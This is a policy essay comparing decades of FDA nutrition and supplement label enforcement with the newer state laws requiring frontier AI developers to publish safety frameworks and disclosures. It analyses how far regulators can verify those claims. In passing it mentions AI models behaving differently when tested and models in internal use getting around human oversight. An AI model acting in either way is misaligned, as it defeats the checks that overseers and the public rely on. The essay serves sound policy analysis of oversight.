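# What food label enforcement history implies for verifying frontier AI safety disclosures

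## What food labels and AI safety disclosures promise, and who checks them

Food manufacturers in the United States write their own nutrition labels, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems ("frontier" developers) write their own safety disclosures. In both fields, the law specifies what companies must publish and prohibits certain false statements. Any checking happens after publication and is done by a regulator, an outside laboratory or auditor, or someone who sues. Officials and litigants have more than thirty years of experience with food labels, while California's AI disclosure law took effect in January 2026 and those of New York and Illinois follow in January 2027. Verification here means checking whether a disclosed statement is true, which is separate from checking that a company has published something.

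### How a food label gets onto the packet

The main statute is the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which bans the sale of misbranded food. Food is misbranded if its labelling is false, misleading or incomplete, regardless of what the manufacturer believed, so a missing or incorrect ingredient list breaks the rule. Under the act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most packaged food other than meat and poultry, has written detailed regulations on product names, ingredient lists, nutrient figures and health claims. The George Institute (2024), a public-health research body, lists a prohibition on false and misleading labelling among these regulations.

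The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 amended the older statute. According to FDA's *A Food Labeling Guide*, it requires most foods to carry nutrition labelling and sets specific requirements for claims about nutrient content, such as "low fat", and for certain health messages. The nutrition labelling appears as the Nutrition Facts panel, a boxed table of calories, fats, sugars and vitamins.

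Manufacturers produce the figures in the nutrition panel themselves. They may send samples to a laboratory or add up reference figures for each ingredient. According to its guidance, the FDA does not approve food labels in advance, so its officials usually first see the figures once the product is on sale. To check them, officials have to buy the product and test it, or obtain the company's test results or calculations. The FDA made the second option easier in 2016, when it revised the panel and, as The George Institute notes, required manufacturers to keep records relating to their declarations.

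### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish several kinds of documents with overlapping names. A model card or system card accompanies a new model and reports the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The card includes capability disclosures, which are statements of what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding exploitable software flaws. These statements are usually supported by test scores. In a safety framework, the developer sets thresholds for severe risks and commits to certain steps when a model crosses one. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risks from a developer's models, including any that only its own staff use.

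Developers produced most of this voluntarily before any state required it. California's legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

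California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators, and handles the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. The act lets the developer choose the thresholds. It does not require outside evaluation, only a description of the developer's approach to it.

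Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and a system card can serve as one. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, and a way to contact the developer, which few companies would bother to falsify. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took under the framework. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

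The most important clause for verification bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about compliance with their own frameworks. The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban. The definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, and in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An inflated coding score would normally fall outside this definition and under ordinary consumer protection law, whereas misbranding rules cover every part of a food label. The ban also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that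 were reasonable under the circumstances.

A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover it. That maximum is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would breach the act without owing a civil penalty under it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception, and removed assessments of internal models from public view.

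New York and Illinois copied much of this wording. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same ban on false statements with the same exception. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows the pattern again. Latham & Watkins (2026) gives its penalties and start dates. The three differ mostly in timing, money and recipients:

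| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
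| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General; the act creates no private right to sue | Attorney General only; the act creates no private right to sue |

Illinois went further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. It also requires large developers to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", and neither of the other acts has a similar phrase. Machine-readable summaries make it easier to spot contradictions between disclosures, including those from different years, but do little to show whether a consistently reported result is correct.

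The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and the stricter ones begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers must also publish a summary of their training data, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. The original timetable let the Commission impose fines from August 2026.

### A published document and a true one

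Suppose the panel on a carton of orange juice lists 100 percent of the daily value of vitamin C. An inspector can confirm in a few seconds that the panel is there and has the right format. To find out whether the juice contains that much vitamin C, the inspector needs a laboratory, several cartons and some agreement about how large a shortfall counts as an error.

Suppose a developer writes in a transparency report that its new model fell short of the company's threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. A paralegal in the Attorney General's office can confirm that the developer published the report by the release date and included the required summaries. To check whether the claim is true, someone needs the same version of the model, the test questions, the instructions and tools the testers gave the model, and probably a copy with the safeguards switched off. They also need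 people who know enough biology to judge the answers, and they need to know what the company meant by its threshold. The developer has all of this, but hardly anyone else has more than a little of it.

All three state acts set the same maximum penalty for a missing report and a false one, though a missing report is much cheaper to prove. An enforcer with a small budget will probably pursue missing reports and count the filings it obtains as compliance.

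### "Nutrition facts for AI"

The comparison between food labels and AI documents began with training data. In 2018 Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed a Dataset Nutrition Label, a standard summary meant to help people avoid training on incomplete or biased data. That year Timnit Gebru and colleagues also proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers when it describes nutrition facts as a founding motivation for AI transparency. It partly credits academic advocates of the idea for the EU's data summary requirement and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which makes developers of generative AI post a description of their training data.

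The advocates borrowed the panel, a short standard table that a buyer can read, but not the system for checking whether a panel is accurate. Shen and colleagues argue that this system is weak even for food. They find three failings in data transparency policy, and the one that bears on verification is the "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and any mechanism that ensures they disclose it accurately.

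Shen and colleagues' account of food labelling relies heavily on a 2015 article by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture divide food labels between them and use different definitions and review processes, while the Federal Trade Commission handles deceptive advertising. Hundreds of thousands of claims are on the market. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA secured two court injunctions for misleading labelling. Their paper reports that 48 percent of products in the FDA's random samples from 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later gave up random sampling. Consumers have no federal right to sue, and their suits under state law are expensive and have done little overall to make claims more reliable. Shen and colleagues conclude that government has in practice delegated food labelling to the companies.

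This is somewhat harsher than their evidence supports. A count of injunctions leaves out milder tools such as warning letters, and the 48 percent figure covers two vitamins rather than the whole panel. But their main point, that a duty to publish can run for decades with little routine checking, doesn't depend on either number.

One question about AI data disclosure is whether companies will publish at all. California's AB 2013 names no enforcing agency, sets no standard format and makes no provision for audits. Enforcement would probably run through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the EU AI Act's transparency provisions can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A private plaintiff in California would have to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose, which is harder than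 showing a loss from the use of the data. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books also gives the copyright holders a reason to sue, so it may rationally prefer to keep quiet and risk the small penalty.

The other is whether anyone could tell that a published statement was false. The paper is strongest on this point. A model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text does not prove that the developer left it out of the training data. Questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. Most of what AB 2013 covers can be checked only by someone with access to the data, or through a complaint from a worker, supplier or owner who knows the disclosure is false. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture employ large numbers of scientists and still find it too costly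 to verify a significant share of food products. Agencies with few AI specialists would have far less capacity to check disclosures. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators give enforcement to one properly funded agency, scale penalties to the violation, and avoid mandating disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also build the means of verifying them.

SB 53, an AI safety law, repairs some of the defects found in AB 2013. It names an enforcer, bans false statements outright and sets a maximum penalty 400 times higher. Verification also works differently, because a claim about what a model can do is at least partly a claim about its behaviour, which someone with access to the model can observe. But developers still have an incentive not to report that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Reporting it triggers whatever duties the developer's own framework attaches to that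 threshold, and failing to carry them out is itself a violation. Developers therefore have reason to write their frameworks loosely and to read a borderline test result as a pass.

### "Trust but verify"

The case for disclosure laws starts from the same shortage of information. In September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, Governor Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on governing the technology. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in June 2025. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and proposed a "trust but verify" approach, but endorsed no particular bill.

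The reasoning is roughly that companies hold most of the expertise and nearly all of the evidence about frontier models, so a state that wrote detailed technical rules now would probably write bad ones. On this view, the state should instead require companies to make disclosures that meet clear standards, which would build up evidence for later decisions. But it should not simply take their word. Bommasani and colleagues drew on case studies of consumer products and energy to argue for combining industry expertise with "robust mechanisms to independently verify safety claims and risk assessments". They also recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

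*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the act as combining trust with verification: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The statute clearly provides for the disclosure but does less to provide for verification. It protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks when they report violations to the Attorney General, though amendments removed contractors from this protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents and, if they redact a published document, keep the full version for five years. The Attorney General can also go to court. But no clause directs a state agency to test a model or rerun a developer's evaluation. Singer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that California will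 need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

Five people, including Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho, contributed to both the California report and the critique of AI data transparency, so the critics and advocates of disclosure are not opposing camps here. Their position, taking the two together, is that disclosure laws are worth having and that verification needs its own mechanisms and funding. Whether the state acts provide enough of either depends on the claim, and three questions help to sort the claims.

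Outsiders can check only some claims by testing the product. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice from any shop, but it can't measure added sugar this way, because added sugar is chemically the same as the sugar from the fruit. Similarly, an outsider with ordinary access to an AI model can rerun a public test and compare scores, but can't use this method to learn about the training data or a model the developer has kept for internal use.

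**Who can get the evidence?** When examining the product can't show whether a claim is true, the evidence is in the company's files or with its staff. Food manufacturers must keep records supporting some of their figures, but these help only if an official asks for them. For AI, the evidence includes test logs, the prompts used to get a score, versions of the model that were never released, and what the people who ran the tests remember. A state office may receive some of this in a confidential summary written by the developer.

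For the law to deter false claims, someone must have the legal right to act on them, and the consequence must be large enough for a company to care about it in advance. The legal standard also matters. A wrong figure can make a food misbranded even if its maker believed the figure was correct. Under the three state AI acts, a developer can argue that it made a false statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly ran a weak test and reported the result may well have that defence.

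## Nutrition Facts panels: random tests in the 1990s, targeted tests since

The calorie, fat and vitamin figures on food labels are among the easiest disclosures for an outsider to check. Anyone can buy the food, laboratories mostly agree on how to measure what is in it, and FDA regulations specify how far a figure can be from the measured value before the label breaks the law. Even so, the FDA has tested a random sample of the market only twice, in 1994 and 1996, and since then it has mostly tested products it already suspected of being mislabeled.

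### How the FDA tests a label

Manufacturers can read the procedure in the FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998). An official picks a lot, meaning packages of one product that share a container code or come from a single day's production. The official then chooses 12 shipping cases at random and takes one package from each. A laboratory blends the 12 packages into one composite sample and measures the nutrients in it, normally by the published methods of AOAC International, an association that validates laboratory methods. The last step is a ratio:

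(laboratory value ÷ label value) × 100 = percentage of the label value

The percentage that passes depends on the nutrient:

| Nutrient | Laboratory value must be | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calories, sugars, fat, saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium | At most 120% of the label | Label 6 g of fat, laboratory 8 g: 133%, fails |
| Naturally occurring vitamins, minerals, protein, fibre, carbohydrate | At least 80% of the label | Label 6 mg of vitamin C, laboratory 4.8 mg: 80%, passes |
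| Added vitamins, minerals, protein, fibre | At least 100% of the label | Label 6 mg of vitamin C, laboratory 4.8 mg: 80%, fails |

For a snack bar labeled as 200 calories, the limit is 240, or 120 percent of the label value. The label passes if the composite measures 236 calories (118 percent), even though that is 36 more than the label states, but fails if it measures 245 (122.5 percent).

According to *Food Labeling* (2008), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the FDA allows this margin because natural nutrients vary with soil and weather and because laboratories use different methods and equipment. Manufacturers control the dose of an added vitamin, so they get no margin for it. The limits apply in only one direction, since the FDA usually accepts a reasonable excess of vitamins or a reasonable shortfall in calories or fat. With the margin, a manufacturer whose bars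 average 220 calories can print 200 and expect to pass.

Blending can hide a faulty package. Suppose 11 of the 12 bars contain the labeled 200 calories and the twelfth, because of a production fault, contains 640. The composite averages 237 calories a bar and passes. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses the same 20 percent margin but makes three composites of four packages each, and it fails the lot if any composite is more than about 50 percent off the label. The composite with the faulty bar would average 310 calories, which is 55 percent over. The agency also calculates the risk that its test will reject a correctly labeled lot and the risk that it will accept a mislabeled one.

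The average arguably matters most for calories, since a regular customer eats many bars. But an average is a poor check on a claim that something never happens. If a developer reports that its model refuses to help build a weapon, the model could refuse in 99 of 100 test runs and still help in the other one.

Even the "true" number of calories depends on an agreed method. Label calories are mostly calculated by counting 4 calories for each gram of protein or carbohydrate and 9 for each gram of fat, factors that go back to the chemist Wilbur Atwater. A bomb calorimeter, used in several of the independent studies below, burns the food and measures all the heat, including energy that a human gut would never absorb, so researchers have to correct for the difference. *Nuts, Energy Balance and Body Weight* reports that there is no evidence Atwater ever studied nuts, although the general factors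 apply to them too.

The FDA's test uses an official method and a numerical margin, neither of which the three state AI acts provide. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40 percent of a set of hacking problems, and an outside tester who gives it different tools gets 47 percent. A food lawyer could look up whether a gap of that size on a label is a violation, but an AI enforcer would have to argue about whether the tools were a fair choice and whether seven points make the statement "materially" false.

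### The random tests of 1994 and 1996

In 1994, the first year most packaged foods had to carry the panel, the FDA took 300 randomly chosen products off grocery shelves and had them analyzed. About 87 percent of the nutrient values fell within the allowed range. The figure was 93 percent for calories and 94 percent for fat, the Deseret News reported. In 1996 the FDA repeated the test on another 300 products, with more than 2,000 laboratory analyses, and the overall figure rose to 91 percent. Donna Shalala, then the health secretary, told consumers that their confidence in the label was "well placed".

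That was fair for calories and fat, but labels were much less accurate for some other nutrients. GAO's figures for the worst nutrients show that 48 percent of products were outside the allowed range for vitamin A in 1994 and 47 percent in 1996. For iron, the shares were 32 and 31 percent. For vitamin C, the share fell from 48 to 12 percent, which may mean that manufacturers had fixed something, although the two samples contained different products. The FDA (1996) also put cholesterol and fibre at 80 percent accurate and calcium at 88 percent. The agency described most of the discrepancies as small and blamed part of the vitamin A result on the difficulty of standardising the laboratory method. That explanation is plausible, but it means the agency could not cleanly separate wrong vitamin A labels from weak tests.

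The headline percentages are for individual nutrient values, so they don't show how many panels contained errors. Two thousand tests on 300 products is about seven per product. If 9 percent of values were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all seven values on a panel were right would be 0.91⁷, or 52 percent, and nearly half of the panels would have contained at least one error. Errors probably cluster in the products of careless firms, in which case the share of panels with errors was lower.

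The tests were also limited because a random sample estimates the error rate only for the group of products from which officials drew it. Bonnie Liebman of the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, accepted the 1994 result for brand-name groceries but warned that shoppers still couldn't trust claims at local bakeries and delis. She cited "fat-free" muffins in New York with 10 to 20 grams of fat.

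Still, in these two tests the FDA measured products that nobody had a reason to suspect, which none of its later programmes has done. That is how it learned about the vitamin A shortfalls. Inspectors can't tell from a label that its vitamin A figure is wrong, and shoppers are unlikely to complain because they can't taste the difference.

GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (December 1994) recommended that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture plan one joint assessment of label accuracy. In 1996 the department hired a contractor to analyse 300 products by the FDA's method. The two agencies had no plan to coordinate, but GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented. As of 2008, the FDA had not randomly tested nutrition labels since the 1990s. FDA officials told GAO that the reasons were money and other priorities, and that they planned no more random tests.

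### Why 24 percent is not the error rate of the market

From fiscal year 2000 to 2006 the FDA tested 1,651 products for the accuracy of their nutrition labels and found violations in 401, or 24 percent. The rate was 21 percent for domestic products (178 of 868) and 28 percent for imports (223 of 783). Comparing these rates with the 1990s results doesn't show whether labels got worse, because the earlier tests sampled products at random and the later ones were targeted.

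The results of targeted tests can't show what share of all labels are false, because the products weren't chosen at random. FDA officials told GAO that investigators often chose a product because they had noticed something obviously wrong, such as a candy bar whose panel listed no fat or sugar. If 500 of the 10,000 labels in a market were false, investigators skilled at spotting errors might pick 1,000 products, find 240 with false labels, and report a rate of 24 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. If 4,000 of the labels were false but most of those looked ordinary, for example because they listed a plausible calorie figure that was a third too low, investigators looking for obvious errors would miss most of them. They could again find 240 false labels in 1,000, although the true rate would be 40 percent.

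The unit has also changed. The 24 percent is the share of products with a violation, while the 9 and 13 percent from the 1990s are shares of individual nutrient values.

The violation rate fell from 30 percent in 2001 to 20 percent in 2002, but nobody can tell whether labels improved or investigators chose different products. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. The FDA tested 200 products from Mexico and found 44 percent in violation, but it tested only two from Indonesia and found none. GAO noted that the number of tests was unrelated to the volume of imports or the rate of violations. The FDA could not supply results for 2007 because the employee who analysed them had retired.

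Targeting is a reasonable way to catch offenders. Roughly one test in four found a violation, and targeting finds more violations on a small laboratory budget. The FDA wrote this preference into its instructions to inspectors, *Domestic and Import NLEA, Nutrient Sample Analysis, and General Food Labeling Requirements* (2010). Each district office had a quota of samples, and inspectors were to collect routine surveillance samples only if there weren't enough "for cause" samples to fill it.

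The word "random" in FDA documents can mislead here. Under the 2010 instructions, inspectors still took packages from 12 randomly chosen cases, but those cases came from a lot that someone had already selected. The random choice made the sample representative of that lot but not of the market. The FDA itself warns manufacturers who survey their own products, in its 1998 guide, that estimates from a sample that isn't random "may be statistically meaningless".

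Most of the work under the programme involved no laboratory. Inspectors checked the labels of at least three products per firm for the required elements and collected copies of any that seemed deficient. The FDA needed no physical sample when the label alone showed the problem, as when a product labelled "lowfat" listed 5 grams of fat per serving. When inspectors took labels away for review, they were to tell the firm that hearing nothing back "should not be construed as indicating that the labels are in compliance".

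### Twenty-eight thousand labels

This mixture of reading and testing led to a dispute in 2006. Appropriations committees in Congress had asked the FDA what it was doing about inaccurate nutrition information and misleading health claims. In its report, the FDA implied that inspectors had checked more than 28,000 labels for inaccurate nutrition information over 14 months. CSPI sent the committees a rebuttal, which FoodIngredientsFirst (2006), a trade news site, covered in July. According to CSPI, the inspectors had only looked at whether each package carried a Nutrition Facts panel. Its legal director, Bruce Silverglade, accused the agency of "just eyeballing labels". CSPI asked Congress to make the FDA test the accuracy of panels systematically and give labelling more weight during factory inspections.

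CSPI is an advocacy group and had a reason to prefer the harsher reading, but GAO's figures from two years later support its main point. The FDA's laboratories tested 218 products in fiscal 2005 and 211 in 2006. At that pace they would have tested about 250 in 14 months, or roughly one for every 110 labels in the tally. GAO also found that the FDA had no reliable count of the labels its staff had reviewed, because investigators didn't have to record the number.

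A state office that counts the AI transparency reports it has reviewed could mislead a legislature in the same way.

### The 2025 revision

On 24 June 2025 the FDA announced the first overhaul of its 2010 instructions. They grew from 33 pages to 61, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Updates Food Labeling Requirements Compliance Program* (2025), a law firm's note. The main changes listed in the FDA's notice are that inspectors now treat sesame as a ninth major allergen, follow new guidance on gluten-free labelling, and use the 2016 version of the Nutrition Facts panel. The limit for a "gluten-free" claim is 20 parts per million, and Morgan Lewis' *FDA Updates Food Labeling Compliance Program* (2025) advises companies to keep documents that support the claim.

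In its notice, the FDA promises better oversight and more consistent data, but it doesn't mention random testing or announce a survey of the market, and neither law firm reports one. *From Lab to Label*, a blog post by the nutrition testing company Mérieux NutriSciences, describes the revision as authorising more frequent laboratory analysis. The FDA's notice doesn't support that, and more frequent analysis of suspicious products would still leave the error rate of the market unknown. On the public evidence, random testing has not resumed, and the last national estimate is from 1996.

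### What independent laboratories found

Academic researchers have filled some of the gap, with smaller samples and different rules. Two studies came out in October 2025. One of them, *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector* (Finlay, Jones and colleagues, 2025), tested the calorie figures that England has required on the menus of large restaurant, pub and café chains since 2022. In April and May 2024, the researchers bought 300 items from 60 outlets in Liverpool and Milton Keynes and had a laboratory measure their calories in a bomb calorimeter. Of the 236 items in the main analysis, 35 percent had a menu figure more than 20 percent away from the measured one. The average gap, in either direction, was 21 percent. Menus overstated calories more often than they understated them, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the menu figures were on average only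 17 calories too high.

Finlay and colleagues also tested whether trained reviewers could pick out inaccurate figures. Before the visits, a researcher and a trained nutritionist read each outlet's online menu and, judging much as an enforcement officer might, agreed on one item whose figure looked wrong or, failing that, whose portions seemed likely to vary. The 59 items they chose were about as accurate as the rest. The study was too small to settle the question, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory, but it suggests that trained reviewers are good at spotting an implausible label, such as a candy bar listed as having no sugar, and much worse at spotting a plausible but false number. England's enforcement officers have little besides this kind of judgment to go on. Government guidance tells them to check that the figures are present and that the business used an acceptable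 method to calculate them, and says that testing accuracy may not be practical.

Some of the error comes from variation between portions of the same dish, which no label can prevent. The researchers bought the same dishes from the same chains in both cities, and only 73 percent of the Milton Keynes portions came within 20 percent of the Liverpool ones. Pubs varied most, with 46 percent of items outside that margin, possibly because their cooks have more freedom over portions and preparation.

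The other October 2025 study, *Sodium Content and Label Discrepancies in Processed and Ultra-Processed Foods in Bangladesh*, found that 40 percent of packaged products declared too little sodium, 24 percent declared too much, and 9 percent gave no sodium information. A 2024 Indian study, *Nutrient profiling assessment of packaged snack foods with nutrition-related claims*, found that one brand of chips declared 7 grams of fibre but contained 0.3, and declared 420 milligrams of sodium but contained 570. Italian researchers tested plant-based milks in 2023 for *Assessment of the Accuracy of Nutrition Label and Chemical Composition* and found calories and fat outside the European tolerances in 83 percent of products.

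These percentages can't be averaged into a general error rate because the researchers chose narrow categories, often ones they had reason to worry about, and judged them by different national margins. The percentages do show that large errors persist where nobody tests regularly.

The largest study, *Accuracy of Canadian Food Labels for Sodium Content of Food* (Fitzpatrick, Arcand and colleagues, 2014), used access-to-information requests to obtain the Canadian agency's results for 1,010 products from 2006 to 2010. The agency had chosen most of them through routine monitoring and some because of complaints. It judged 16.7 percent unsatisfactory on at least one of five nutrients. The rate was highest for sodium, at 18.4 percent, and was 14.2 percent for calories. For these nutrients, the agency failed a product only when the laboratory value was too high. Fitzpatrick and colleagues stress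 that every unsatisfactory product contained more of the nutrient than its label declared, but the agency's rule makes this weak evidence that labels tend to understate. The raw differences are better evidence. Of 219 products tested for calories, 152 measured above their label and 62 below.

Trans fat was the exception in the Canadian data, with only 4.3 percent of products unsatisfactory. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that a government trans fat monitoring programme that began in 2007 had made companies pay closer attention to that figure. If so, companies were most careful about the number they expected someone to check. Fitzpatrick and colleagues add that the agency afterwards stopped monitoring label accuracy altogether.

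An older American study, *Food label accuracy of common snack foods* (Jumpertz, Venti and colleagues, 2013), measured the calories in 24 popular packaged snacks. Finlay and colleagues report that the snacks contained more calories on average than their labels stated. They give two different figures, 96 percent and 70 percent, for the share of snacks within 20 percent of the label, so only the direction of the error is safe to use.

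For restaurants, the best American evidence is *Accuracy of stated energy contents of restaurant foods* (Urban, McCrory and colleagues, 2011). The team bought 269 items from 42 randomly selected restaurants in Massachusetts, Arkansas and Indiana. On average the stated figures were off by an insignificant 10 calories. But 19 percent of the items contained at least 100 calories more than stated, and the understatement was concentrated in the foods with the lowest stated calories, which are the ones a dieter would order. The team then tried to buy the 17 most understated items again and got 13 of them. These had averaged 289 calories over their stated figures the first time and averaged 258 over the second time. Oversized portions on one day would not explain both results, so the stated figures themselves were probably wrong.

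*The accuracy of stated energy contents of reduced-energy, commercially prepared foods* (Urban, Dallal and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study by the same group, also reported more calories than stated in diet meals, on average 18 percent more in restaurant dishes and 8 percent more in frozen supermarket meals. Neither result was statistically significant, because the study tested only 39 foods and the results varied widely.

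### How many checks are enough

The FDA dropped random testing partly for lack of money, so it helps to know how much random testing a regulator needs. Suppose a share p of all claims is false and an official checks n of them, chosen at random. Each claim has a probability of 1 − p of being true. The chance that all n are true is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of finding at least one false claim is the remainder:

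1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of claims are false, checking 20 finds at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Checking 59 raises that to 95 percent. Rarer falsehoods cost much more to find:

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 20 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 25% | 99.7% | 11 |

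The formula does not include the size of the market, so 59 random tests work as well for 10,000 labels as for a million. The FDA ran between 146 and 335 targeted tests a year from 2000 to 2006, so it could have run 59 random ones a year. Those would have shown whether false labels were common, though a precise estimate would have required a sample closer to the 300 of the 1990s.

Finding a false label somewhere in the market is much easier than deterring any particular company from mislabeling. The number of domestic food firms under the FDA's jurisdiction grew from about 51,000 in 2001 to more than 65,000 in 2007. The agency tested an average of 124 domestic products a year. If every firm had been equally likely to be tested, each could have expected a test about once every 500 years.

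There are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers, so a regulator can check them all instead of sampling. The formula is also inaccurate for a group this small, because it assumes that each pick leaves the pool unchanged. If one of 12 developers has published a false claim, checking six of them has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and checking all 12 is certain to find it. The formula gives 41 percent and 65 percent.

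A regulator could also sample the claims within each document. Suppose a system card makes 200 checkable claims and ten are false. Twenty random checks would have a 66 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. But a developer has no reason to spread its falsehoods evenly. It has the most reason to distort the claim about whether the model crossed a dangerous threshold. If that is the only false claim among the 200, 20 random checks have a one in ten chance of finding it. A sensible regulator would therefore check every developer's threshold claims every time and draw at random from the rest, without announcing the draw. The FDA's 2010 instructions instead announced routine sampling in advance, with a calendar of the product groups that inspectors would collect each quarter.

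This calculation assumes that a check always exposes a false claim, as laboratory calorie tests nearly always do. If a check exposes a false claim only with probability s, the chance of finding at least one in n checks is 1 − (1 − ps)^n, where p is the share of claims that are false. When p is 5 percent and s is one half, the regulator needs 119 checks instead of 59 for a 95 percent chance of detection. For AI disclosures, s will often be well below one, because an outside tester may lack the developer's tools or the model may behave differently under test. If outsiders can't access a model at all, s is zero for claims about it, and no number of checks will expose a false one.

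## Dietary supplements: few checks, and tests that can be fooled

American law classes vitamins, herbal capsules and protein powders as food, and their labels are much like those on other packaged food. Outsiders can buy these products and send them to a laboratory, but some label claims are harder to check than calorie counts. Two common tests, DNA barcoding for herbs and nitrogen measurement for protein, can give wrong results, and a dishonest manufacturer can exploit the nitrogen test.

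### What the 1994 act left to the maker

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which amended the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers products that people swallow to add vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids or similar ingredients to their diet. A drug company must show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and works before selling it, but a supplement maker decides for itself that its product is safe and its label accurate, and starts selling. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA generally has to prove that it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury.

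The act does require some notices. A maker that uses an ingredient new to the American market since October 1994 usually has to send the FDA evidence of safety 75 days before sale. A maker that claims an effect on the body, such as "supports sleep", must keep evidence for the claim in its own files, notify the FDA within 30 days of first using the claim, and print a disclaimer that the agency has not evaluated it. Neither notice covers whether a capsule contains the amount on its label.

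That depends on manufacturing rules, which the act authorised and the FDA finished in 2007. A maker must check the identity of its ingredients, set specifications for the strength and purity of the finished product, and keep records. It chooses its own specifications and tests, much as SB 53 lets an AI developer choose its own risk thresholds.

Once a supplement is on sale, the FDA can use the tools it has for other food. GAO lists an informal letter for a minor violation, a warning letter for a serious one, a meeting with the company, and finally seizure of the goods or a court injunction. In 2008 the agency could only ask companies to recall products. In 2011 Congress gave it the power to order recalls, but only where contaminated or otherwise adulterated food, or an undeclared allergen, is likely to cause serious harm. A capsule with half its labeled dose would not normally qualify.

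### Melatonin

Melatonin, a hormone people take to help them sleep, has about the simplest label claim in the industry. The label gives the number of milligrams of one chemical. A laboratory can check that number directly by dissolving the tablet, separating the liquid's components in a column (liquid chromatography), and measuring how much melatonin comes out.

In 2017 Lauren Erland and Praveen Saxena published a test of 31 melatonin supplements from 16 brands. They bought all of them at grocery stores and pharmacies in Guelph, Ontario, according to Sleep Review. In more than 71 percent of the products, the melatonin content was over 10 percent off the label, Physician's Weekly reports, and it ranged from 83 percent less than the label to 478 percent more. At those extremes, a tablet labeled as 3 milligrams would hold about half a milligram or more than 17. Lots of the same product varied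 by as much as 465 percent, so a good result for one bottle is weak evidence about a bottle from another lot.

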